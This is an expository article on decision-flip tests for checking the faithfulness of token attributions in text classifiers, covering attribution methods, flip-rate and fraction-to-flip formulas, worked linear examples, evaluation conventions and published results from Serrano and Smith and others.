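# Decision flips as a test of token attributions in language-model classifiers

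## Token attributions and what it means for them to be faithful

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "toxic" or "harmless" for a comment. Many classifiers are neural networks with millions of internal numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a given review was labeled positive. A token attribution is an attempt to explain the label by giving each token (a word or a piece of a word) a score meant to show how much it contributed. Decision-flip tests check these scores by removing the highest-scoring tokens, running the classifier again and recording whether the label changes.

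### From a review to a decision

Take the review "The plot drags but the acting is wonderful", an invented example with invented numbers. The classifier splits it into tokens, here eight words, and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. An encoder, which makes up most of the network, turns the embeddings into new vectors that mix in information from the surrounding words, so that the vector at "wonderful" also carries traces of "acting". In the design that Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, describe, an attention layer then gives each token a weight between 0 and 1, with all the weights summing to 1, and adds up the encoder's vectors in those proportions. A last layer turns the sum into a raw score $z$ for each label, and a function called softmax converts the raw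 scores into probabilities:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}}$$

If the raw scores are 2.0 for "positive" and 0.6 for "negative", the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20. The decision is the label with the highest score, so this review is classified as positive. The margin is the gap in probability between that label and the runner-up, here 0.60. With only two labels, the top label's probability has to fall by more than half the margin before the decision changes, so a drop of 0.29 would not change it.

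### Ways of scoring the tokens

Attention weights are the easiest attribution to obtain, because the classifier has already computed them. Chrysostomou and Aletras also rank tokens by the gradient of the prediction with respect to each weight, and by the product of weight and gradient. But each weight applies to an encoder vector, which holds information from the whole sentence, so a high weight at "is" does not necessarily mean that the word "is" had much effect on the prediction.

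A gradient can also go back to the input, where it measures how fast a label's score would change if a token's embedding moved slightly. This gives one number per component of the embedding. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual ways of reducing these numbers to a single score, such as averaging them or taking the length of the vector. Taking the length keeps the size of the effect but discards its direction. Gradient times input multiplies each component of the gradient by the matching component of the embedding and adds the products, so a token can count for or against the label.

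Plain gradients fail where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays level after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although without it the output would have been 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information (for text they use embeddings of all zeros), moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

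$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the real input and its output at the baseline.

The leave-one-out method, which needs no calculus, scores a word by how much the probability of the predicted label falls when the word is deleted and the classifier is run again. If deleting "wonderful" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.80 to 0.55, the word scores 0.25. If deleting "drags" raises it from 0.80 to 0.90, that word scores −0.10. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) used a version that measures the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive review, "bonehead" scored −0.82 because the model gave the correct label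 a higher likelihood without it.

Local surrogates approximate the classifier near one input with a simpler model that a person can read. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. Words are added one at a time, and each word's attribution is the change in output when it is added, averaged over all possible orders.

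Lundberg and Lee proved that within the family of additive explanations, only the Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must sum to the model's output, an absent feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem takes as given what the model outputs when some features are missing, and that this choice has its own consequences. For text, someone has to decide whether to delete a missing word or replace it with a mask symbol.

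Sorting the scores from any attribution method ranks the tokens, and a flip test requires only that ranking. Different methods can produce very different rankings. Bastings and colleagues show that, for one film-review sentence and one BERT model (BERT is a widely used pretrained encoder), the token "eastwood" ranks highest by gradient length, lowest by both gradient times input and LIME, and somewhere in the middle by integrated gradients. A developer who suspects that the model relies on actors' names could not tell from these rankings whether it does.

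Some of the disagreement is about what "contribution" means, so more careful computation would not remove it. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where both baselines are 0 and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it sets the output. The Shapley value splits the credit evenly because the output stays at 0 while either input is at its baseline. They concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

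### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

An attribution can seem plausible to a reader without being faithful to the classifier. Bastings and colleagues cite work by Kaushik, Ross and others on BERT sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews. When a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", these models largely ignore the rest of the text. If a review calls a film dreadful and ends with that rating, an attribution that highlights "dreadful" would seem reasonable to any reader. But if the classifier took its label from the rating, the attribution is unfaithful.

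An attribution can also be faithful but look implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the words behind one of its predictions, though none of them has anything to do with religion. A person wouldn't sort the posts by these words, but it is believable that the classifier did, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was useful because it exposed a model that would fail on posts from other sources.

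Confusing an explanation's persuasiveness with its faithfulness can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A persuasive but false explanation may be the worst thing to give that judge. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the size and design of transformer language models make the problem worse.

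Jacovi and Goldberg reject testing faithfulness by asking people whether an attribution looks right or by comparing it with words that annotators have marked as evidence. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Annotators mark the words that ought to matter, but a model can reach the right answer for bad reasons, and its mistakes need explaining as much as its correct answers.

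Showing that users work better with the explanations does not establish that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their own accuracy would go up, even though the highlights had no connection with what the model had used.

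An attribution can't be checked directly against the model's real reasons, because no list of those reasons exists. A programmer can print every weight and intermediate value of the network, but working out from them how much each word counted is the job of an attribution method. Bastings and colleagues got around this by planting the reasons themselves. They enlarged ordinary datasets by 20% with examples containing artificial tokens that determined the label, and trained models on the mixture. These models scored at least 99.7% on test sets where only the planted tokens predicted the label, while models without that training scored 50%, which is chance. We therefore know which tokens should rank highest in the planted examples, but we don't know this for an ordinary classifier reading an ordinary review.

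Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always disagree on some inputs, and a search for counter-examples will eventually find every method unfaithful. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given task or kind of input.

### Erasure as a substitute

A model's reasons can't be observed directly, so most tests of faithfulness are based on its behaviour. One such test is erasure, which means deleting, masking or otherwise neutralising part of an input and running the model again. If the prediction relied on certain tokens, removing them should change the output. Li and colleagues erased single words and also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg describe erasure as a "stress test" for heat-maps, the coloured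 highlights usually used to display attributions.

The test rests on the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They report it as a working assumption of the field but don't endorse it. The parts may not be independent. In "a wonderful, superb film", for example, either adjective may be enough for "positive", so removing one changes almost nothing even if the model used both. Removing words may also leave a text unlike anything in the training data, which can change the output for reasons unrelated to lost evidence.

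DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language classifiers, turned erasure into two measures that most later work uses. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that the model gives to label $j$ on input $x$, where $j$ is the label it originally predicted, and $r$ for the tokens that the explanation picks out. Comprehensiveness is the fall in that probability when those tokens go:

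$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

Sufficiency is the fall when nothing else stays:

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The names are confusing because sufficiency measures a shortfall. In the running example, suppose the explanation is the single word "wonderful". Removing it lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.80 to 0.55, so comprehensiveness is 0.25. If the word on its own gets 0.95, sufficiency is −0.15, because the probability of "positive" rises once "drags" is removed. Comprehensiveness can also be negative, if removing the tokens that were supposed to explain the prediction makes it more probable.

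Both formulas need a definite set of tokens, but an attribution gives only a ranking. DeYoung and colleagues therefore erase the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. As a control, they do the same with randomly scored tokens. The figures below are their results for a BERT-based classifier on film reviews. Agreement measures how highly the ranking places the words that human annotators marked.

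| Source of the ranking | Agreement with annotators (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agrees best with the annotators but has the lowest comprehensiveness of the three real methods. LIME barely beats random scores on agreement but comes first on both of the other measures. This reversal doesn't occur on two other datasets in the benchmark, one for checking claims against sources and one for judging whether one sentence follows from another, where LIME leads on both agreement and comprehensiveness. Some of LIME's advantage is expected, since it fits its scores to the model's output on texts with words missing, and comprehensiveness is also measured by removing words.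 Erasing random tokens gives a comprehensiveness of 0.058, so attention's 0.129 is a little over twice what one gets with no explanation.

These measures track changes in probability, but the size of a change doesn't determine whether the decision flips. Removing "wonderful" lowered the example review's positive probability by 0.25, and the review was still classified as positive. A review that started at 0.55 would turn negative after a drop of 0.06. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, list comprehensiveness and sufficiency alongside decision-flip scores as measures of faithfulness, but question whether the measures agree. They cite work by Chan and colleagues in which the explanations that needed the fewest erased tokens to flip a decision could have the worst sufficiency.

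## How the flip scores are computed

A flip test looks only at the label, so it works even on a classifier that returns the word "positive" and no probability. For a single text it goes like this:

1. Run the classifier on the full text and note the label it predicts, whether or not that label is correct.
2. Compute the attribution for that label and sort the tokens from the highest score to the lowest.
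3. Erase the top-ranked token.
4. Run the classifier on what remains.
5. Compare the new label with the original one. If they match, erase the next token in the ranking too and return to step 4.

The ranking is computed from the full text and doesn't change as tokens are erased. Each rerun erases the next token in the ranking without restoring the earlier ones, so the third rerun is missing the three top-ranked tokens.

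### The scores and their directions

Write $c(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to text $x$, $x_{:k}$ for the $k$ top-ranked tokens, and $x \setminus x_{:k}$ for the text without them. Over a test set of $N$ inputs, the flip rate at $k$ is the share of inputs whose label differs from the original once the top $k$ tokens are gone:

$$\text{FR}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[c(x_i \setminus x_{i,:k}) \neq c(x_i)\right]$$

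The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A higher flip rate is better, because a ranking that puts the decisive tokens first should change more labels with the same number of erasures. The single-token flip rate, $\text{FR}(1)$, is also called Decision Flip - Most Informative Token (DFMIT). Ranking sentences instead of tokens and erasing the top one gives the single-sentence flip rate.

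The fraction to flip measures how far down the ranking one has to go. For an input with $n_i$ tokens it is

$$F_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\min\{k : c(x_i \setminus x_{i,:k}) \neq c(x_i)\}$$

A lower $F_i$ is better. Papers usually report its mean over the test set, called Decision Flip - Fraction of Tokens (DFFOT).

The single-token flip rate and the fraction to flip are easy to confuse because both are fractions between 0 and 1. A single-token flip rate of 0.10 means that one input in ten changed its label, while a fraction to flip of 0.10 means that on average a tenth of each text's tokens had to be removed to change the label. If a new attribution method raises both scores, it has improved on the flip rate but got worse on the fraction to flip.

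The test also works in reverse: keep only the top $k$ tokens, erase everything else, and check whether the label stays the same.

$$\text{FR}_{\text{keep}}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[c(x_{i,:k}) \neq c(x_i)\right]$$

When only the top-ranked tokens are kept, a flip counts against the attribution, so a lower score is better. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) use both versions in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, under the names decision flip without rationale and decision flip with rationale. The two scores can conflict when the text has redundant evidence. In "a wonderful, superb film", either adjective is enough to support the label, so the label stays the same whether one adjective is erased, which counts against the attribution, or is the only word kept, which counts in its favor.

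Chen and colleagues had to adapt the rerun step because their models make a series of decisions. An agent follows a written instruction through photographed buildings, deciding at each step where to go next. If the instruction begins "Go to the living room", then by the second step the agent has already read "living" and stored what it needs. Erasing the word then may change nothing, even if the word mattered. They therefore erase the tokens from the instruction at the start, force the agent along its original route, and compare decisions only at the step they want to explain.

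### Where the measures came from

The earliest of these scores is the fraction to flip, which Nguyen (2018) called the "switching point" in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*. It is the number of words one has to delete before the predicted label switches, divided by the number of words in the document. Arras and colleagues had earlier deleted words that supposedly supported the correct label and measured the classifier's accuracy, which fell on documents it had originally classified correctly and rose on those it had misclassified. Their method requires knowing the correct labels. Nguyen explained the predicted label instead, so the test can run on unlabeled text and needs only the classifier's decisions. Because the deletions happen in the raw text, the test also works whatever features the classifier uses internally, such as characters.

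One of Nguyen's classifiers was a logistic regression, a linear model in which each word's contribution is known exactly. Deleting words from such a model's input in order of their contribution changes the label with the fewest possible deletions. This gives a minimum switching point to compare with the results of LIME or any other method that has to estimate the contributions.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied the idea to attention weights in classifiers with five or ten labels. They wanted to know whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, so they erased at that layer and left the text unchanged. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran only the last part of the network. Without the rescaling, the summed vector would shrink toward zero in a way that never occurred in training. This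 is an easier test for attention than deleting words, because the weights don't have to account for the mixing that the encoder has already done.

Serrano and Smith ran the same procedure with three other rankings: a random one, one by gradient, and one by gradient times attention weight. Ideally, they would have compared the number of items erased with the size of the smallest set that flips the decision, but a sequence of $n$ items has $2^n$ subsets, which is more than a million for a 20-word sentence. If another ranking repeatedly flips decisions with fewer erasures than attention, then attention is not finding the smallest set. But a ranking that needs fewer erasures than all the others tested might still be far from the best one.

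Chrysostomou and Aletras adopted both the single-token version and the fraction version and gave them their current names. They went back to deleting tokens from the input itself, arguing that people read the scores as statements about input tokens. The "fraction" erased in a paper may therefore be a share of the attention weights, as in Serrano and Smith, or a share of the words or word pieces, as in Chrysostomou and Aletras. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, wrote out formulas for a single input, and the 2025 survey by Palikhe and colleagues still lists both scores among the standard tests of faithfulness.

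### One ranking, several scores

A small linear classifier, for which we know the correct ranking, shows how the scores behave. Our example is the invented review "a great cast and a moving story", which has seven tokens. The classifier gives "great" a weight of 1.2, "moving" 0.9, "cast" 0.2, "story" 0.1 and the other three tokens 0. It sums the weights to get 2.4, adds a fixed number called the bias, and predicts "positive" if the result is above 0. The correct ranking is great, moving, cast, story, then the rest. We compare it with a poor ranking that begins cast, great, story, moving.

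With a bias of −0.5, the total is 1.9. Erasing "great" lowers it to 0.7 and erasing "moving" lowers it to −0.2, so the correct ranking flips the decision after 2 of 7 tokens, a fraction of 0.29. Erasing tokens in the poor ranking's order changes the total to 1.7, 0.5, 0.4 and then −0.5, so the decision flips after 4 of 7 tokens, a fraction of 0.57. The correct ranking has the lower fraction to flip, as it should.

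In the next case, only the bias changes. The table also gives the margin, assuming the classifier converts its total into a probability with the logistic function.

| Bias | Total for the full text | Margin | Correct ranking flips after | Poor ranking flips after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| −0.5 | 1.9 | 0.74 | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| +0.5 | 2.9 | 0.90 | never | never |

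The correct ranking lists the words by their contributions, which are the same in every row, so it is equally correct in each. But its fraction to flip doubles from the first row to the second, and the third row has no flip because the classifier labels even an empty text positive. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the attribution was good on one input and useless on another.

The arithmetic behind this is short. Let $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ be the contributions in the order in which one erases them, and $s$ the total for the full text. The decision flips at the smallest $k$ for which

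$$w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_k \geq s$$

A flip score depends on both the ranking, which affects the left side, and how far the input was from the boundary between the labels, which affects the right side.

The single-token flip rate has the same problem in a cruder form. In this example it separates the correct ranking from the poor one only when the bias is −1.5. At a bias of −0.5 both rankings get 0, because erasing the top word of either one doesn't flip the decision, even though only the correct ranking puts the most important word first. The reverse test separates them at −0.5, since keeping only "great" gives 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, which preserves the positive decision, and keeping only "cast" gives −0.3, which flips it. But at −1.5 the correct ranking fails the reverse test too, because "great" alone gives −0.3 and a positive score requires both adjectives. At +0.5 every subset of the words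 scores positive, so every ranking passes the reverse test.

Nguyen found that margin also matters in real classifiers: the more confident the prediction, the more words had to be deleted to switch it. For a small neural network classifying film reviews, the rank correlation between confidence and the switching point was 0.81 for both leave-one-out and gradient scores, and 0.93 for LIME with only 500 samples. Even when words were deleted at random, the correlation was 0.58.

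Measuring probabilities instead of labels doesn't remove the problem. Nguyen also tried a score based on the fall in probability over the first ten deletions, and its correlation with confidence was −0.87 for leave-one-out. An input that starts with a high probability tends to lose less of it in ten deletions.

The flip score also depends on how many words carry the evidence. In Nguyen's logistic regression, the best possible order of deletion changed the label after an average of 4.5% of the words in film reviews and 16% in newsgroup posts about Christianity or atheism. Nguyen suggests that a few words such as "terrific" can settle the sentiment of a review, while the evidence for a topic is spread over more of the text. Because these are the lowest figures any attribution method could have reached, the difference between them does not reflect the quality of the explanations.

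Comparing two rankings on the same classifier and inputs is fair in this respect, because the margins are the same for both. Comparing two classifiers is riskier, because a change in training that made a classifier less confident would improve its flip scores without improving the attributions. This is a concern for Chrysostomou and Aletras's results, since their main proposal adds a component to the classifier and so changes the model along with the ranking. They show that accuracy stays about the same, but equally accurate classifiers can have quite different margins.

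Comparing a ranking with a random erasure order helps, since the margin affects both. With a bias of −0.5, the example's decision flips once both "great" and "moving" are erased, which takes 5.3 erasures on average when the seven tokens are erased in random order. With a bias of −1.5, erasing either adjective is enough, and a random order takes 2.7 erasures on average. The correct ranking takes 2 erasures in the first case and 1 in the second, which is 37.5% of the random average both times. The percentages match exactly only because the example is so simple, but the first case's fraction to flip of 0.29 is easier to judge next to the random order's 0.76 than by itself.

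### The fraction to flip as an area

Researchers sometimes draw a curve instead of reporting a single number. For any share $t$ between 0 and 1, let $S(t)$ be the share of inputs that have not yet flipped when a share $t$ of their tokens is gone, that is, the share of inputs with $F_i > t$. The curve starts at 1 and steps down each time another input flips for the first time. The area under it is the mean fraction to flip:

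$$\int_0^1 S(t)\,dt = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}[F_i > t]\,dt = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i$$

The area under the curve equals the mean flip point, because each input adds a strip of height $1/N$ that runs from 0 to the point where it flips. For example, if three inputs flip at 1/7, at 2/7 and never, and the last is given a value of 1, the curve has height 1 up to 1/7, height 2/3 up to 2/7 and height 1/3 from there on. The area is 3/21 + 2/21 + 5/21 = 10/21, or 0.48, which is also the mean of 1/7, 2/7 and 1. This holds only when the horizontal axis shows the share of tokens erased. If it shows the number of tokens erased, the area is the mean number of erasures.

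The curve shows more than its area does. One ranking might flip half the inputs almost at once and the other half only at the end, while another flips every input halfway through. Both have a mean fraction near 0.5, but the first puts the decisive tokens near the top for half the inputs and the second does so for none. Serrano and Smith report the spread of the fractions as well as their typical size, which reveals such differences.

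$1 - S$ is the flip rate at the corresponding depth only if a decision never flips back. Suppose that in the review "a great cast but a dull story", "dull" has a weight of −0.8, the other weights are as before, and the bias is +0.4. The total is 1.1, so the classifier predicts "positive". An attribution based on the length of the gradient ranks the words by the size of their weight and ignores the sign. Erasing "great" first brings the total to −0.1, and the decision flips. Erasing "dull" next brings the total to 0.7, and the decision flips back to "positive", where it stays until no words are left.

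The fraction to flip for this review is 1/7, an excellent score, but the flip test at any $k$ from 2 to 7 records no flip, the worst possible result. Both are correct, because the fraction to flip depends only on when the label first changes, while the flip rate at $k$ depends only on the label at that depth. A paper that plots flip rates at several depths and treats the area above them as the mean fraction to flip would get 6/7 for this review instead of 1/7.

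### Conventions that change the numbers

The fraction to flip is undefined when the label never changes, and papers handle this case differently. Serrano and Smith removed items until none were left, then fed the last layer a vector of zeros. If the classifier gave that vector the original label, an input could finish the procedure without flipping, and they excluded such inputs. They also excluded inputs with only one item, which can be ranked in only one way. Chan and colleagues keep the inputs that never flip and give them a score of 1. Chrysostomou and Aletras define the score as an average over the test set and state no rule, but they report averages as high as 0.91 on a collection of tweets, which suggests that they also give these inputs a score of 1. The formula in Palikhe and colleagues doesn't cover this case either.

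How one treats reviews that never flip can matter more than the quality of the ranking. For the three reviews in the table above, with biases of −1.5, −0.5 and +0.5, the correct ranking has a mean fraction to flip of 0.21 if one leaves out the review that never flips and 0.48 if one counts it as 1. The poor ranking gets 0.43 under the first rule, which looks better than the correct ranking's 0.48 under the second.

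An input can fail to flip only if the classifier gives it the same label as the empty text. For any other input, every ranking must produce a flip by the time the last token is removed. Chan and colleagues make the related point that flips are less likely for inputs that share the empty text's label, so the score partly measures the classifier's bias toward certain labels. If a classifier with two labels gives the empty text a positive label, this could affect every review it labels positive. Counting inputs that never flip as 1 then makes the average depend on how many positive reviews the test set contains. It also gives these inputs the same score as inputs that flip only when the last token is removed.

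Exclusion avoids this but can hide a ranking's failures, because the same input can flip under one ranking and not under another. In the review with the dull story, a ranking that starts with "dull" and continues with "great", "cast" and "story" takes the total to 1.9, 0.7, 0.5 and then 0.4, so the label never changes. This ranking is badly wrong because it puts the strongest evidence against the label first, but excluding the review would remove that failure from the ranking's average. It is safer to exclude an input for all rankings or for none, and to report how many inputs never flipped.

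The definition assumes that tokens are erased one at a time, with a rerun after each. Erasing several tokens between reruns saves time but rounds every result up to the next check. With steps of two tokens and a bias of −1.5, the correct ranking and the poor ranking in the example both flip the decision at the first check, so they get the same score. Larger steps also miss a decision that flips and flips back between two checks. The five depths at which DeYoung and colleagues measure comprehensiveness stop at 50%, so if they were reused here, an input that flips at 60% would look like one that never flips.

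The unit of erasure matters too. BERT and similar models split less common words into pieces. Suppose a tokenizer cut "moving" into "mov" and "ing" and the classifier lost the word's contribution only when both pieces were gone. At a bias of −0.5 the correct ranking would then flip after 3 of 8 pieces, or 0.38, where it had flipped after 2 of 7 words, or 0.29. A single-token test might erase one piece and leave a fragment that is not a word. Grouping the pieces into words avoids this, but then someone has to decide how to combine the scores of the pieces. (Whether to delete a token or put a mask symbol in its place is a separate choice, which can also affect the result.)

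Text length limits what the fraction can show. In a 20-word sentence, the fraction to flip can't be lower than 0.05, however good the ranking. Chrysostomou and Aletras also used hospital discharge summaries that average 2,180 words, where a fraction of 0.10 is about 220 words, far more than a doctor would accept as an explanation. Their BERT classifier can take up to 512 word pieces, so they gave it only the beginning and end of each summary. If the denominator counts only the text given to the model, 0.10 is about 51 pieces. The flip rate at $k$ has the opposite problem, because erasing ten tokens removes half of a 20-word sentence but only a twentieth of a 200-word review.

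The measures also differ in how much computation they need. Chan and colleagues counted the classifier runs required for each, excluding the first run on the full text. The single-token score needs one run per input. The fraction to flip needs as many runs as it takes to reach a flip, up to the length of the text.

| Dataset | Average tokens per text | Runs for the single-token score | Runs for the fraction to flip | Runs for comprehensiveness |
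|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 20.3 | 1 | 9.3 | 5 |
| AG (news articles) | 47.7 | 1 | 30.0 | 5 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 193.1 | 1 | 78.7 | 5 |

A bisection search would need far fewer runs, about eight for a review of 193 tokens. It would erase half the tokens, check the label, then move up or down the ranking depending on the result. But it is guaranteed to find the first flip only if the decision never flips back, and checking that would require the runs that bisection skips.

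## Removing the single most important sentence

The single-sentence flip rate is the share of texts whose label changes when the top-ranked sentence is erased. It works like the single-token flip rate but removes much more text, about a quarter of a four-sentence product review. It excludes one-sentence texts because erasing the sentence would leave nothing to classify.

### Choosing the top sentence

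Some attribution methods can score sentences directly. Leave-one-out can delete a sentence instead of a word, and SHAP can add and remove whole sentences. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared sentence and token attributions for transformer classifiers and pointed out that SHAP needs much less computation to score sentences. A text of 200 tokens has $2^{200}$ subsets of tokens, so SHAP can only sample them. If the same text has ten sentences, it has only 1,024 subsets of sentences, and SHAP can try them all.

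For a classifier with two labels, no ranking has a higher single-sentence flip rate than leave-one-out. The decision flips when the predicted label's probability drops below 0.5, and the top sentence in the leave-one-out ranking is the one whose deletion lowers that probability the most. If deleting that sentence doesn't flip the decision, deleting any other single sentence won't either. With more than two labels, leave-one-out can miss a flip, because deleting a different sentence may lower the predicted label's probability less but raise the runner-up's more.

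Even with many labels, one can find the maximum flip rate by deleting each sentence in turn and counting the texts in which at least one deletion changes the label. A review of 16 sentences takes 16 reruns. Knowing the maximum makes a flip rate much easier to interpret. A rate of 0.10 is a good result if the maximum is 0.12, even though it is far below 1.

Many attribution methods score only tokens, so finding the most important sentence requires combining the token scores, and the choice between summing and averaging can change which sentence ranks first. If sentence A has 20 tokens that score 0.05 each and sentence B has 4 tokens that score 0.2 each, A has the higher sum (1.0 against 0.8), but B has the higher mean (0.2 against 0.05).

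| Sentence | Tokens | Score per token | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| B | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Suppose adding the token scores within each sentence ranks sentence A first, but averaging them ranks sentence B first. The flip test would then erase a different sentence depending on which method is used, and might give a different result, even though the token attributions are the same.

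Summing a sentence's token scores matches the test more closely than averaging them, because erasing a sentence removes all its tokens at once. Zafar and colleagues justify the sum for SHAP and integrated gradients, whose token scores add up to the model's output. If the tokens contribute independently, a sentence's contribution is the total of its tokens' scores. The mean measures how concentrated the evidence is. It may suit a reader who wants a short highlight, but it can rank "Loved it" above a long sentence that does more to support the label.

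The effects of tokens in the same sentence are often not independent. For "A wonderful, superb film", leave-one-out might give each adjective a score of 0.02 because the other remains, so the sentence's token scores would sum to about 0.04. Deleting the whole sentence removes both adjectives and might lower the probability by 0.40. The sum of leave-one-out scores would then miss most of the effect that a direct sentence score measures.

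The signs of the token scores also affect how sentences rank. In "The plot drags but the acting is wonderful", "wonderful" scored 0.25 and "drags" scored −0.10, which add up to 0.15. Attention weights and gradient lengths are never negative, so with those methods "drags" would raise the sentence's rank as evidence for "positive".

### A control of similar length

A long sentence usually contains more evidence than a short one, so removing it is more likely to change the label, even if the sentences were ranked without using the model. Suppose the label of each 150-word review depends on a single word that is equally likely to be anywhere in the text. Removing a 30-word sentence would remove that word 20% of the time, and removing a 12-word sentence would remove it 8% of the time. A method that always picked the longest sentence would therefore change the label much more often than one that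 picked a sentence at random.

The random control should be another sentence of about the same length. If the text has none, one can erase the same number of consecutive words from elsewhere, though this cuts sentences apart. Matching the length matters most when sentences are ranked by summed token scores, because sums favor long sentences. Mean scores tend to rank short sentences highest, so an unmatched control removes more text than the test does and makes the attribution look worse than it is.

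Sentence length also affects internal processing in transformers. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) deleted sentences one at a time from passages that language models had to answer questions about. Within passages, sentence length accounted for 5% to 30% of the variance in attention and in how far a deletion moved the model's internal representation.

### Serrano and Smith's single-removal test

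Serrano and Smith measured single-sentence flips in hierarchical attention networks. In these classifiers, one attention layer combines the words of each sentence into a sentence vector, and a second combines the sentence vectors into a document vector. The last layer predicts a label from the document vector. Before each attention layer, a recurrent network processes the sequence step by step in both directions. This design is older than transformers such as BERT, so the results may not carry over to them.

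They trained one network on each of four datasets. Yahoo Answers has questions on ten topics, with an average of 6.2 sentences. The other three contain star-rated reviews: IMDB (ten labels, 16.2 sentences), Amazon (five labels, 4.3 sentences) and Yelp (five labels, 7.0 sentences). For each text, they zeroed the weight of the top-attended sentence, rescaled the other weights and checked whether the label changed. They then did the same with a different, randomly chosen sentence from the same text. As in their ranked removals, they left the text itself unchanged.

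The table gives the percentage of test texts with each combination of outcomes.

| Dataset | Only the top removal flips | Only the random removal flips | Both flip | Neither flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

Adding the first and third columns gives the share of decisions that flip when the sentence with the most attention is removed: 9.2% on Yahoo Answers, 14.4% on IMDB, 10.3% on Amazon and 10.4% on Yelp. Removing a random sentence flips 1.8%, 3.6%, 5.4% and 3.4%, respectively. The top sentence therefore flips more decisions than a random one on every dataset, about five times as many on Yahoo Answers but less than twice as many on Amazon. Serrano and Smith found it startling that removing the top sentence so rarely changed the decision, given that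 these networks typically spread their attention over ten sentences or fewer.

Beating the random sentence is less impressive than it sounds. The control was a uniform draw, with no matching for length, but in this design the weights matter more than the lengths. Let $h$ be the document vector, $h_t$ the vector of sentence $t$ and $\alpha_t$ its attention weight. Removing the sentence and rescaling the other weights changes the document vector to $h'$, and a little algebra gives

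$$h' - h = \frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(h - h_t)$$

The fraction is 1.5 for a weight of 0.6 and 0.11 for a weight of 0.1. Unless the lightly weighted sentence is very unusual, removing the heavily weighted one will move the document vector much further. Even with this large advantage, removing the top sentence flips the decision in only about one text in ten.

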